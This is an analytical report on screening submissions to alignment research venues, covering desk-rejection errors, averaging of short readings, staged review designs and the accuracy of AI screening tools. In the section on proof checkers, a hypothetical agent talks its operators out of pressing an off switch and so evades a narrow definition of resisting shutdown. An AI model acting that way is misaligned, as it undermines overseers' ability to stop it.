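Card and DellaVigna's correlation of 0.32 gives a rough estimate of how often a reasonably good editor would make B's mistake, if citations (on a logarithmic scale) and editors' impressions both follow bell curves. An editor who desk-rejects half of all submissions would reject nearly a fifth of the most-cited 1% of papers. That is much better than a lottery, which would reject half of them, but it is still a lot of exceptional papers to lose.

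Averages can also mislead. *PNAS*, a general science journal, used to offer members of the US National Academy of Sciences a separate route to publication. Rand and Pfeiffer analyzed more than 2,600 *PNAS* papers and found, according to The Scientist, that members' papers got fewer citations on average than those that went through standard review, but the top tenth of members' papers got more than the top tenth of the others. Lighter screening may have let in both more weak papers and more remarkable ones, or academy members may write more remarkable papers.

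There is a good argument against worrying too much about these rejections. Every famous rejected paper in these studies became famous because its authors submitted it elsewhere or posted it online, and readers found it. The harm was mostly delay, about 234 days per rejection in Paine and Fox's survey. Exceptional papers may also be the ones whose authors are least likely to give up.

That argument applies only to papers that were eventually published. An exceptional paper that its author abandoned after a desk rejection has no citations and appears in no list of editors' mistakes. The risk of losing such a paper is probably greatest when an unknown author works on an unusual question that suits only one or two venues, as is the case for a fair amount of alignment theory.

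### What citations could show about alignment papers

Alignment venues can trace their rejected papers more easily than most venues can, because most of these papers stay online as preprints or LessWrong posts. Citation counts would be harder to interpret, because the audience is small. A paper whose quality and topic would earn it five citations on average will, by chance, get two or fewer about one time in eight, and eight or more about as often. A venue that desk-rejects 30 papers a year would need to pool several years of data, or combine its data with other venues', before comparing average citation counts would be informative.

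Venue effects may be especially large in a small field. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* (2017) followed papers rejected by a specialist journal on social simulation. The rejected papers that other journals published averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for papers in the specialist journal, even though many of the rejected papers had gone to journals with higher impact factors. The editors may have chosen the better papers, but simulation researchers presumably also read the specialist journal. A rejected alignment paper could similarly end up in a respectable journal that few alignment researchers read.

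Citations also miss some of the influence that alignment researchers care about most. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations don't record adoption by industry or use in public policy. An AI company could change how it monitors its models because of a paper and never cite it. A paper that persuades researchers to abandon a hopeless method may reduce the number of later papers that could cite it. A paper on a training method can collect thousands of citations because the method makes products better, whether or not it makes them safer.

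An alignment journal would probably learn most from the comparison Card and DellaVigna made between desk-rejected papers and papers rejected after review. The journal publishes neither group, so its own prestige can't explain a difference in citations. If the desk rejects were cited just as often, the editors would have reason to doubt their quick judgments. They could also spend a few hours a year rereading any desk rejects that later attracted unusual attention, to learn whether they had misjudged the paper or correctly declined a popular benchmark.

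## Can several short readings replace a full review?

Several short readings can probably rank submissions about as well as full review does, in much less expert time, if the short version shows most of what makes a paper good. Nobody has tested whether this is true of alignment papers, and it probably isn't for some kinds.

### Averaging and its limit

If a full review takes two hours and reading a short summary takes six minutes, the six hours that three reviewers spend on one paper are enough for 60 short readings. Each short reading is less reliable than a full review, but averaging them cancels out errors that differ from reader to reader.

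Suppose each reader's score is the paper's quality plus a random error. Set the variance of quality across papers to 1, and call the variance of one reader's error *v*. If the readers' errors are independent, the average of *k* scores has an error variance of *v* ÷ *k* and correlates with quality at

1 ÷ √(1 + *v* ÷ *k*)

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate *v* at 2.45 for a full review, based on the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees in 2014. The average of three full reviews then has an error variance of 2.45 ÷ 3 = 0.82 and correlates with quality at 0.74. The average of sixty short readings would do equally well even if each reading had an error variance of 49, twenty times that of a full review. A single reading that noisy would correlate with quality at only 0.14.

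This is too optimistic, because the errors are not independent. Everyone who reads the same summary misses whatever it leaves out. If this shared error has variance *c*, the average has an error variance of *c* + *v* ÷ *k*, and extra readers reduce only the second term. The table shows the correlation with quality if one short reading is twice as noisy as a full review (*v* = 4.9).

| Short readings | Expert time | No shared error | Shared error of 0.5 | Shared error of 1 |
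|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 2 hours | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 6 hours | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | – | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

With no shared error, twenty short readings easily beat the 0.74 of three full reviews and take a third of the time, but with a shared error of 1, no number of short readings matches the full reviews. The first few extra readers still help a lot in every column, because one reader's own error is so large. Older research on grant panels is roughly consistent with this. According to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, one study found that five evaluators were the best trade-off, and another found that reliability was greatest with about ten.

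### Do summaries show enough?

ASPLOS, a conference on computer systems, tried short readings in its 2021 round. Authors submitted a two-page abstract along with the full paper. The template from ASPLOS (2020) included a question about what the award citation would be if the paper won a test-of-time prize ten years later, which makes an author name one lasting contribution. At least six people read each abstract and judged whether the submission belonged in the top half.

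About 55% of the submissions went on to full review by at least five people, mostly the same ones. A paper usually needed support from a majority, but one "strong accept" from a committee member, or from an outside reviewer with strong expertise, was also enough.

Christos Kozyrakis and Emery Berger, who chaired the committee, compared the two rounds in an article for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects. Reviewers who read both versions gave them the same score on a four-point scale 45.5% of the time, and scores one step apart another 37.7%. Only 1.5% of the score pairs went from one end of the scale to the other. This suggests that the abstracts left out little that mattered to these reviewers. But the reviewers may have wanted to stay consistent with their first scores, and the comparison covers only papers that advanced.

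SIGOPS's *A New ASPLOS Conference Submission Process* reports 398 submissions in total, so about 176 never got a full review. The chairs think it very unlikely that any of these would have been accepted, since no committee member had championed them. They may be right, but they didn't check. Unlike most conferences that used short readings, IJCAI, which used quick votes, audited its rejections.

A direct comparison of short and full grant proposals is less encouraging. In *Using simplified peer review processes to fund research*, Herbert, Graves and colleagues (2015) collected 72 real proposals to Australia's national medical research council. Official panels of 12 worked from about 100 pages per proposal and funded 15 of the 72. In the experiment, panels of seven read only the nine-page research plan and the applicants' track records. Separately, two reviewers read only the plan, its references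 and a synopsis.

These decisions matched the official ones for 72% and 74% of the proposals, close to the 75% that Australian researchers had called acceptable in a survey. However, most proposals fail under any system, so even unrelated decisions would often match, and a panel that rejected everything would have matched the official decisions for 79% of the proposals.

| | Panels of seven | Two reviewers |
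|---|---|---|
| Proposals they would have funded | 17 | 6 |
| Of these, funded officially | 6 | 1 |
| Number expected by chance | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Agreement with the official decision | 72% | 74% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 65% | 74% |
| Officially funded share of the proposals they rejected | 16% | 21% |

Random rejection would also have given 21% in the last row, so the two reviewers did no better than chance. The panels of seven did slightly better, although the sample is too small to be sure. The short proposals may not have caused the disagreement, because two official panels would also have disagreed with each other, and Herbert and colleagues had no second official panel for comparison. Still, a venue shouldn't expect much from two short readings.

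*Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, 2015), led by two of the same researchers, describes four funding rounds that used proposals of under 1,200 words. It has no full proposals for comparison.

Innovation Growth Lab describes a randomized test that the Dutch Research Council ran in an early-career competition. Half of the panellists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. The two groups' rankings did not differ detectably. Perhaps a paragraph tells a panellist enough, but panellists may also mostly judge the CV, in which case the result doesn't show that short readings would work for a venue that wants to judge papers on their merits.

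### Do summaries save time?

Reviewing abstracts first saved ASPLOS little effort. If reviewing an abstract takes a fifth as long as reviewing a paper, as the chairs assume, six abstract reviews equal 1.2 full reviews. The 55% of submissions that advanced then got five full reviews each, which adds an average of 2.75, for a total of 3.95 per submission. The chairs describe their usual process as three full reviews, plus two more for papers that advance, which averages 4.1 if the same 55% advance. ASPLOS therefore got more opinions on each paper for about the same effort, as its chairs wanted. To reduce reviewing, a venue short of experts would have to send fewer papers to the second round or give each one fewer reviews.

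Some funders have saved more reviewing effort. Morgan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing health research grant applications*, found that a process that began with outlines needed 208 peer reviews on average, compared with 423 for a one-stage process. Full applications also scored slightly higher after an outline stage (6.82 against 6.46 out of 10), as we would expect if that stage had removed weaker proposals.

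The US National Science Foundation got a less clear result. In 2012, two of its biology divisions began asking for four-page preliminary proposals, and about 75% of these went no further. Arbuzov and colleagues summarize a 2017 evaluation by Abt Associates, a consulting firm. Reviewers' workload fell by 26% in one division and 18% in the other, but it also fell by 24% in Abt's comparison programmes, so the preliminary stage may have saved reviewers almost no work. Funding rates for full proposals doubled, from 15–17% to 28–34%, but this doesn't show better selection, because most proposals had already been eliminated. The divisions also limited each researcher to two proposals per cycle, so it is hard to tell what the preliminary proposals alone achieved.

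### Averaging at two observatories

Observatories have tested averaging on a much larger scale, though with whole proposals instead of summaries. At the European Southern Observatory (ESO), about six referees grade each request for telescope time before they meet. ESO ranks each telescope's proposals by average grade, starting with the best, and draws a line where they add up to 70% of the total time requested. The panels normally don't discuss proposals below the line, but ESO brings back any whose grades varied widely, and any panel member can ask to reconsider one.

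Patat (2018), in *Peer-Review Under Review*, analysed about 15,000 of these proposals. On average, one referee's top quarter included only about a third of the proposals in another's, when chance alone would give 25%. Two panels of six would agree on about 55%. The averaging formula predicts nearly the same improvement:

- In a bell-curve model, an overlap of one-third means that two referees' grades correlate at about 0.2.
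- The averages of six such referees would correlate at 6 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 0.6.
- A correlation of 0.6 gives an overlap of 54%.

Patat's 55% also comes from a model, but Patat checked that model against real groups of three referees.

ESO's rescue rule is useful because an average can't distinguish a proposal that everybody finds mediocre from one that two referees love and four dislike. Referees' scores are noisy and will often differ widely by chance, so many rescued proposals are probably unexceptional. Wang's study of ICLR rejects also suggests caution, since papers with one standout score were later cited about as much as papers chosen by lottery. But ESO's rule only gets a proposal discussed, so a mistaken rescue wastes little time.

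ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, went further by having applicants review each other's proposals. Since 2021, each team has had to name a member who ranks ten other proposals from best to worst and comments on them. If that person doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. Each proposal gets ten rankings, and ALMA combines them without a meeting.

Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared five rounds of distributed peer review with eight earlier rounds of expert panels. In 2019, 158 panellists wrote 10,702 reviews, an average of 68 each. In 2025, 1,106 reviewers wrote 15,931, an average of 14 each. The number of reviews rose by half, even though there were slightly fewer proposals. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) gives the smaller load per reviewer as the main motivation for the system, since a reviewer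 with fewer proposals can read each one more carefully.

The applicants were about as consistent as the panellists had been before their meetings. A proposal's ranks typically varied by 2.63 places, compared with 2.59 in a simulation based on panellists' scores before discussion and 2.40 in one based on their scores afterwards. Individual opinions were still very noisy. For 26% of the proposals, one reviewer ranked the proposal first and another ranked it last. Two reviewers put the same pair of proposals in the same order only 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

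That level of agreement also implies a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers. By the averaging formula, two groups of ten reviewers would correlate at about 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the NeurIPS committees in 2021. ALMA's final rankings may therefore be more repeatable than NeurIPS decisions, even though ALMA's reviewers agree less with one another.

ALMA also began hiding applicants' names from all reviewers in 2021, so Carpenter and Corvillón can't separate the effects of the two changes. They had no independent measure of which proposals deserved telescope time. A better test is to use both methods on the same proposals. The Research on Research Institute and the Volkswagen Foundation did this for grants and found some overlap in the outcomes, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025). Two ordinary panels would probably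 also agree only partly.

### The staged funnel

Arbuzov and colleagues combine short summaries with ranking by applicants in a design for large conferences that they call the staged funnel. With 1,000 submissions, it works like this:

1. An AI system reads every full paper and turns back the 200 that look least ready, because they are badly written or contain basic errors of reasoning. It does not judge the idea. A conference can leave out this gate, and the next section covers how well AI can do such a job.
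2. The AI drafts a short summary, or gist, of each remaining paper. Every gist follows the same template, which covers the problem the paper tackles, its main idea, what it claims to have found and what evidence supports that. The authors then spend about 30 minutes correcting and approving the draft.
3. Each submission names one of its authors as a peer. Peers receive random sets of ten gists and put each set in order, taking about an hour per set. Twenty different peers sort each gist, and its average place becomes its score.
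4. The 300 papers with the best scores each get three full reviews. The reviewers check whether the paper delivers what its gist claims, and a confirmed flaw eliminates it.
5. The conference ranks these finalists by combining gist scores and full reviews, then accepts the top 245. It weights the two by the number of judgments behind them, 20 to 3, so the gist score makes up 87% of the total.

Expert time comes to 3.4 hours per submission, compared with 6 hours for three full reviews of everything:

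- Sorting: 800 papers × 20 readings × 0.1 hours = 1,600 hours
- Full review: 300 papers × 3 reviews × 2 hours = 1,800 hours

The peers sort the gists instead of scoring them because each score would take about 15 minutes, so the same hours would produce only eight scores per paper. Sorting also removes the effect of harsh and generous readers. The main drawback is that the 700 papers that don't become finalists get no written review from a person. Their authors receive the AI's report and, if the paper passed the gate, its approximate rank.

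In the simulation, the funnel accepts 95.5% of the papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10% in quality, compared with 74% under today's process. It accepts 0.3% of papers from the bottom half, compared with 5% today. The table shows how the 95.5% figure and repeatability change when the readers are worse than assumed.

| | Papers in the top 3–10% accepted | Accepted papers that a rerun would accept again |
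|---|---|---|
| Today's process | 74% | 50.5% |
| Staged funnel, as assumed | 95.5% | 72.6% |
| Gist sorting twice as noisy | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Gist sorting three times as noisy | 85.8% | 60.4% |
| All peer judgments six times as noisy | 74.2% | 50.5% |
| AI gate eight times as noisy | 87.6% | 66.8% |
| Some error shared by all human readers | 81.5% | 56.5% |

All of these results come from simulations. Arbuzov and colleagues took the noise of today's reviews from NeurIPS data, but they had to assume how noisy the gist sorting, the peers and the AI gate would be. Their main runs assume that a peer who spends six minutes on a gist judges the paper as accurately as a reviewer who spends two hours on the full text. That is a very generous assumption, but the results don't depend on it much, because averaging twenty readings removes most of the extra noise. The time saved is more sensitive to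 how long a gist takes to read. If it takes 12 minutes instead of six, the funnel needs 5 hours per submission instead of 3.4.

Shared error is the more serious problem. In the last row of the table, gist readers and full reviewers share the same error, so full review has no advantage. A poor summary would cause an error shared by all gist readers but no full reviewers, and Arbuzov and colleagues don't test that case.

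By a rough calculation with their figures, leaving out the AI gate, the sorting stage would cut about 14% of the papers in the top 3–10% if the gists had a shared error variance of 0.5, and about 24% if the variance were 1. With the larger variance, the funnel could accept at most 76% of these papers, barely more than today's 74%, and the final ranking would lose some of those because it relies heavily on the same gist scores.

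Nobody knows the real figure. A conference could estimate it with fairly little effort by asking people to rank summaries of papers that already have full reviews, then comparing their ranking with the one from the reviews.

### Which alignment papers survive a summary?

The shared error is probably smallest for experiments. A summary can state what the researchers measured, on which models, and what they found, and a reader can tell from that whether the result would be interesting.

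Theorems are harder to judge from a summary, which can show why a result would matter if it were true but not whether the proof works. That is acceptable in a first stage, because full reviewers check the proof later. The ASPLOS chairs call it "absolutely fine" for a flawed paper with an interesting idea to reach the second round. However, readers may reject a good theorem if its value lies in something a summary obscures, such as an unusually weak assumption or a new proof technique.

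Conceptual papers probably do worst, because their evidence is the argument. Suppose a paper argues that a popular method of supervising AI systems can't work. A short gist has room for the conclusion but not for the steps that would persuade a sceptic, so twenty sceptical readers would all rank it low, and adding twenty more wouldn't help. Two pages, as at ASPLOS, would at least let the authors set out their premises and answer the obvious objection, although each reading would take longer.

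It is easy to find enough readers but harder to find qualified ones. ILIAD's organisers received about 25 submissions. Twenty readings of each would make 500, or two sets of ten per submission, so each peer would spend about two hours and read most of the other papers' summaries. But if only three of a decision theory paper's twenty readers know the subject, the average mostly reflects the views of the seventeen who don't. The readers may well make the same errors too, since people in a small field read the same posts and pick up the same opinions.

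ALMA's experience is mildly reassuring, because reviewers who said they knew little about a proposal's topic wrote comments that other reviewers rated about as highly as specialists' comments. But a reviewer can write a helpful comment and still misjudge the proposal, and astronomers probably share more training than decision theorists and machine-learning experimentalists do.

Averaging also penalises papers that divide readers. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari, who proposed in 2009 that telescope applicants rank one another, feared that the process might favour "conservative mediocrity". The simulation can't test this because none of its papers split opinion.

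A rule like ASPLOS's, which lets one qualified reader who strongly supports a paper send it to full review, would help with both problems. It also adds little reviewing work. ASPLOS had planned to advance 50% of submissions and raised this to 55%, partly to make room for these papers, so the rule added at most about 20 papers. An alignment venue should probably limit this power to readers who know the topic, because in a small field authors may have friends among the readers.

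A journal can't easily sort papers in tens, because they arrive one at a time, but several editors can each score a summary. Take the earlier example of a journal with 250 submissions and 600 expert hours a year:

| Readers per summary | Hours spent on summaries | Papers that can then get three full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 95 |
| 5 | 125 | 79 |
| 20 | 500 | 16 |

Using five readers instead of one means 16 fewer papers get a full review, but it raises the correlation with quality from 0.38 to 0.58 even if the shared error is as large as 1. That is probably a good trade. Using twenty readers raises the correlation only to 0.67 and leaves the journal almost no time to check whether the papers it picked are correct.

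## How well can AI screen submissions?

AI systems can check a paper's form and references, find many of its errors and pick out many of the weakest submissions, often for about a dollar a paper. They are worse at judging whether a paper matters, and they do little better than chance on papers that human reviewers rate in the middle. No venue appears to have published an audit of papers that AI rejected, so the error rates in this section come from running AI on papers that committees had already accepted or rejected.

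Most of these tests used models from late 2025 or the first half of 2026. Today's models are stronger, so the results probably understate how well AI can find errors. But stronger models may not predict committees' decisions much better, because those decisions are so noisy.

### Form and references

Publishers have automated these checks for years. In 2025, Springer Nature ran one tool on nearly half a million manuscripts to check for elements such as ethics declarations and data-availability statements. At Frontiers, another large publisher, automated checks for plagiarism, manipulated images and suspicious references help filter out about 35% of submissions before an editor sees them. Frontiers stresses that the software only flags problems and doesn't make decisions. The Alignment Journal's founders surveyed such tools while planning their own and found that most are closed source and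 that publishers disclose few details, so outsiders can't tell how many of the submissions filtered out at Frontiers were good papers.

Much of this software would be little use to an alignment venue, which receives no clinical trials and has few settled conventions to enforce. Checking references would help. Existing tools can confirm that a cited paper exists, but tools that check whether it supports the claim it is cited for are only starting to appear, and at least one of them uses only the cited paper's abstract.

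Even the simple check makes mistakes. The organisers of an AI reviewing pilot, described below, used a tool to check 1,356 references in 100 AI-written reviews. It flagged two as possible fabrications, but both were real. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 7% of papers with 50 genuine references. Alignment papers might be wrongly flagged more often, because they often cite forum posts, which bibliographic databases tend to omit. An editor can check a flagged reference in a minute by following the link, so there is no good reason to let the software reject papers automatically.

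The journal's founders also plan to show editors the results of detectors for AI-written text. They want authors to use AI, but they observe that papers whose text is easily recognised as mostly AI-written currently tend to be low quality. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that rejecting papers because they seem AI-written would also catch authors who used AI only to translate or polish their prose. The founders would treat a detector's result as a reason to look more closely, not as grounds for rejection.

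### Finding errors

The largest trial of AI reviewing took place at AAAI's 2026 conference. The organisers gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under $1 per paper, or less than $23,000 in total. Three human reviews of every paper, at two hours per review, would take about 138,000 hours.

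The system ran in autumn 2025 on a frontier model, with credits that OpenAI donated. It examined each paper in five stages, covering the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses about the AI and human reviews. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine measures. The AI reviews led by the most in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61). They scored lower on keeping minor issues in proportion (by 0.38 points), avoiding technical errors of their own (0.22) and avoiding unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

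The survey was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. Among committee members, 47% thought the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

None of this measures triage error, because the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and people made every decision. Committee members could read the AI reviews when deciding which papers to reject early, so the reviews may have influenced some rejections. AAAI is continuing the pilot for 2027 on the same terms, except that reviewers will see the AI review only after submitting their own. CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, is also piloting AI tools for 2027. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues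 (2026) likewise stress that humans remain responsible.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the AI review on known errors. They had a language model make 783 altered copies of 120 accepted papers, each with one inserted error, and counted how often the AI review found the error.

| Kind of planted error | Found by a single prompt | Found by the full AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
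| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Finding three-quarters of the correctness errors is impressive for a dollar, especially since human reviewers miss so much. But the test did not count false objections, which matter more for triage because they can get a good paper rejected.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewer of each paper on a combined measure of quality. A single AI reviewer made 27% of the points that a human reviewer made, about as many as a second human did (26%). Most of its incorrect points came from misunderstanding a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long papers, or inflating minor issues. The first two weaknesses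 are a problem for alignment theory, because its methods vary so much and its papers are often long.

The prompt can also change the error rate. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on computer programs. They wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The result may not carry over to papers, but a venue that asks AI to justify its objections should check whether doing so produces more false ones.

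The newest comparison favours AI even more. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that on every measure they could construct, AI reviews were better than well-paid expert reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. Earlier results were mixed. King and Worthington cite a comparison of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria. A better review would probably help an editor, but it doesn't guarantee a better decision about the paper.

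### The Alignment Journal's plan

The Alignment Journal's founders want to use AI at the desk in two steps:

1. The software looks for significant problems that an editor can verify by reading a paragraph or two. These include factual errors, mathematical mistakes, unreliable inferences and failures to address standard counterarguments. At first it only informs the editor.
2. If the flags prove accurate, the software returns flagged papers to their authors before an editor sees them, with an explanation. The authors can resubmit once they affirm that they have considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems.

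A false flag under the second step would be much less harmful than a desk rejection, because the authors could work out why the criticism was wrong and resubmit immediately. But some would probably take it as a rejection and go elsewhere, and the journal would have trouble distinguishing them from authors who had found a fatal error. The founders accept that returning papers automatically shifts work onto authors, and consider it justified only if the problems raised are consistently real, significant and the authors' responsibility.

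One option is a modified report from Refine, a commercial reviewing service that charges about $30 per paper. Reports on 250 submissions would cost $7,500, about what the founders expect to pay for full reviews of two or three papers at $3,000 each. They would run a cheaper check first, so that they wouldn't have to pay for reports on a large number of junk submissions.

The plan makes sense because the editor doesn't have to trust the AI. But if most weak alignment papers are dull rather than wrong, the software will return few of them.

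### Judging significance

AAAI's respondents complained most often that the AI reviews misjudged novelty, significance and impact. The system also did poorly on significance in the planted-error test, where it found only 45% of the errors of that type. The stage dedicated to significance had found 53%, so the system sometimes detected an error and then left it out of the final review. Those omissions should be easy to fix.

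Comparisons between AI ratings and the Unjournal's are more encouraging. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research publicly instead of accepting or rejecting it. The experts rate papers on seven criteria and still differ substantially from one another, according to *Just Ask the Model*, which compares their evaluations with AI ones. The Alignment Journal's founders report that overall ratings from the strongest models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings did with each other. Smaller and older models did much worse.

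The comparison covers only about 33 to 45 papers. With 40 papers, a measured correlation of 0.5 could plausibly reflect a true correlation between 0.2 and 0.7, so the models could be considerably better or worse than a human rater. The Unjournal doesn't use AI ratings in its editorial process. Its working policy encourages evaluators to use AI for extensive checks that nobody could do by hand, but discourages them from using it for overall ratings.

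Significance may be especially hard to judge in alignment. Whether a paper meets the Alignment Journal's criterion of value depends on what researchers have read and argued about this year. A model can search for recent papers, but the journal's founders think judging importance often comes down to taste, which experts find hard to put into words.

### Predicting the decision

Venues could also use AI scores to predict the outcome of full review and reject the lowest-scoring papers without it. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research done largely by AI, tried something similar, using AI scores to decide which papers advanced. Of 253 scored papers, 79 went to human experts and 48 were accepted. Those numbers don't show how many of the other 174 the experts would have accepted.

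*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) comes closest to measuring a triage error rate. Georgantas owns AIPR, the commercial reviewing tool being tested, but fixed the hypotheses in advance and released the data. AIPR scored 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, using GPT-5.4-mini and a detailed rubric. ICLR had accepted six of the 59 papers in the lowest-scoring band. Half of the sample had been accepted, a far higher share than at the real conference. At ICLR's actual acceptance rate, about 4% of the papers in the lowest band would be false rejections.

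Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) got less favourable results in *PaperScorer*. They trained a model, also called PaperScorer, on past decisions without showing it any reviews, and compared it with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on recent ICLR papers. They report how many accepted and rejected papers each model classified correctly, so both triage error rates can be calculated. The table assumes an ICLR acceptance rate of 27% in the first row and 31% in the others, to match each study's data. The models in the last three rows saw images of the pages.

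| AI system | Share rejected | Error rate among rejects | Share of good papers lost | Error rate for a full committee (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini with AIPR's rubric | 27% | 4% (2–9%) | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| PaperScorer | 56% | 18% | 31% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 22% | 51% | 20% |

The last column again comes from the bell-curve model of NeurIPS committees. All four systems did far better than random rejection, and the last three did slightly worse than a committee. IJCAI's voters and chairs rejected 48% of papers with half the error rate of random rejection. PaperScorer rejected 56% with an error rate about two-fifths lower than random rejection, and it used none of the senior members' time.

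GPT-5.4-mini did much better than GPT-5.5, which is odd for an older and smaller model. Luck may be part of the reason, since GPT-5.4-mini's result depends on six accepted papers. The rubric may have helped too. Konan and colleagues also used versions that authors had revised after review, so some rejected papers may have lost their most obvious faults. For a venue that uses AI to reject the weakest quarter or third of its submissions, a reasonable guess is an error rate between 4% and 13%.

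These systems were most accurate on the papers that reviewers rated lowest, which is what triage requires. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often misjudged both the highest-rated papers and the middling ones. In Georgantas's sample, two of the 50 accepted papers chosen for talks landed in the lowest band. The rate was the same 4% for ordinary accepted papers, so there is no sign that outstanding papers were less likely to land there.

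A model's decision to accept or reject a paper can depend heavily on how it reads the paper. In a sample in which ICLR had accepted half of the papers, GPT-5.5 accepted 74% when it saw page images, 50% when it saw text and 10% when it worked as an agent that could inspect both. Its rankings were much steadier than its decisions, so a venue should use the scores to rank papers and then choose its own cutoff instead of using the model's.

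Scores for the same paper also vary between models and between runs. Georgantas found that only 59% of the papers in GPT-5.4-mini's lowest band were also in the lowest band of the larger GPT-5.4. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model tested, gave identical scores in all ten runs for only 56.5% of ICLR papers. Averaging ten runs is cheap but, as with short readings, doesn't remove any error the runs share.

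It is also unclear what the models are responding to. When Konan and colleagues shrank all of a paper's pages into a single image, the share of text a model could read fell from about 80% to 30%, but PaperScorer's accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%. They suspect PaperScorer scores papers partly on how they look. A simple formula based on features such as length, references and figures reached 61%, not far below GPT-5.5's 63–64%. An alignment venue that screened this way might favour long, well-illustrated experimental papers over short, plain theoretical ones.

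Simple methods can outperform language models. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) compared a language model with a word-frequency method for screening about 960 proposals to a national programme. The language model wrongly excluded 175 proposals, while the word-frequency method wrongly excluded 68. A venue should therefore test any AI screen against a simpler method before relying on it.

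Konan and colleagues estimate that committees' inconsistency limits any predictor of their decisions to about 80% accuracy on a balanced sample, where guessing would score 50%. They also found that making PaperScorer larger barely helped. A much more capable model might disagree with reviewers more often because it understands papers better than they do, but this test would count those disagreements as errors.

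Reviewers may not welcome AI screening, however well it works. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews, and support for AI rejections would probably be lower.

### What a proof checker settles

AIPR could not re-derive proofs, and Georgantas lists the flaws it missed as a result among the reasons it scored some weak papers too highly. A formal language such as Lean is a better tool for checking theoretical papers. An author can use it to write the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof precisely enough for a small program to check whether each step follows. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions, and reviewers don't need to check the algebra.

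People must still judge whether the formal statement captures what matters. Suppose a paper claims to prove that a certain kind of AI agent never resists shutdown, and the checker accepts the proof. A reader then finds that the definition of "resist" covers only disabling the off switch, so an agent that talks its operators out of pressing the switch would count as cooperative. The paper's title is then misleading even though the theorem is valid.

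A proof can also pass the check when the theorem's assumptions contradict one another. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, and the result applies to no agent. Or an author might add the hard part of the proof as an extra axiom. Software can list the axioms, but somebody has to decide whether they are acceptable.

When a proof is written so that a machine can check it, the venue can find out whether it is valid before anyone reads the paper. The editor can then read two or three pages of definitions and statements instead of forty pages of argument. The venue can also trust a correct proof by an unknown author as much as one by a famous author.

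But checking validity then screens out few papers. AI systems can now write formal proofs, so an author could submit ten correct theorems that nobody needs. Triage of those papers would depend almost entirely on significance, which AI and hurried editors both judge least reliably. Much alignment work also can't be checked this way. The doubtful step in a conceptual paper is often the one from a tidy definition to a real AI system, and no proof checker can verify that step.

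### When authors and screeners use the same models

Suppose 100 papers each contain one serious error, and an AI reviewer finds 76 of the errors, which is the AAAI system's rate for correctness. If the authors run the same system before submitting and fix whatever it finds, 24 papers still contain an error when they reach the venue. The venue then runs the system again and finds few or none of the remaining errors, because they are the ones it tends to miss. The 76 corrections improve the literature, but the editor can now learn almost nothing from a clean report.

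The Alignment Journal's founders therefore prefer tools that authors and reviewers can't easily replicate. They make an exception for desk review, presumably because many people who submit weak papers won't have run any checks.

Authors can also learn to tailor their papers to the AI screener. During a conference held on *AiraXiv* (2026), an open-access platform with AI reviewers, authors revised about 19% of submissions, and the new versions generally scored higher. The revisions may have improved the papers or merely fitted them to the scorer, and we can't tell which from the scores. AI-written submissions got lower average scores than human-written ones, among both accepted and rejected papers, which is some evidence that AI reviewers don't favour AI-written prose.

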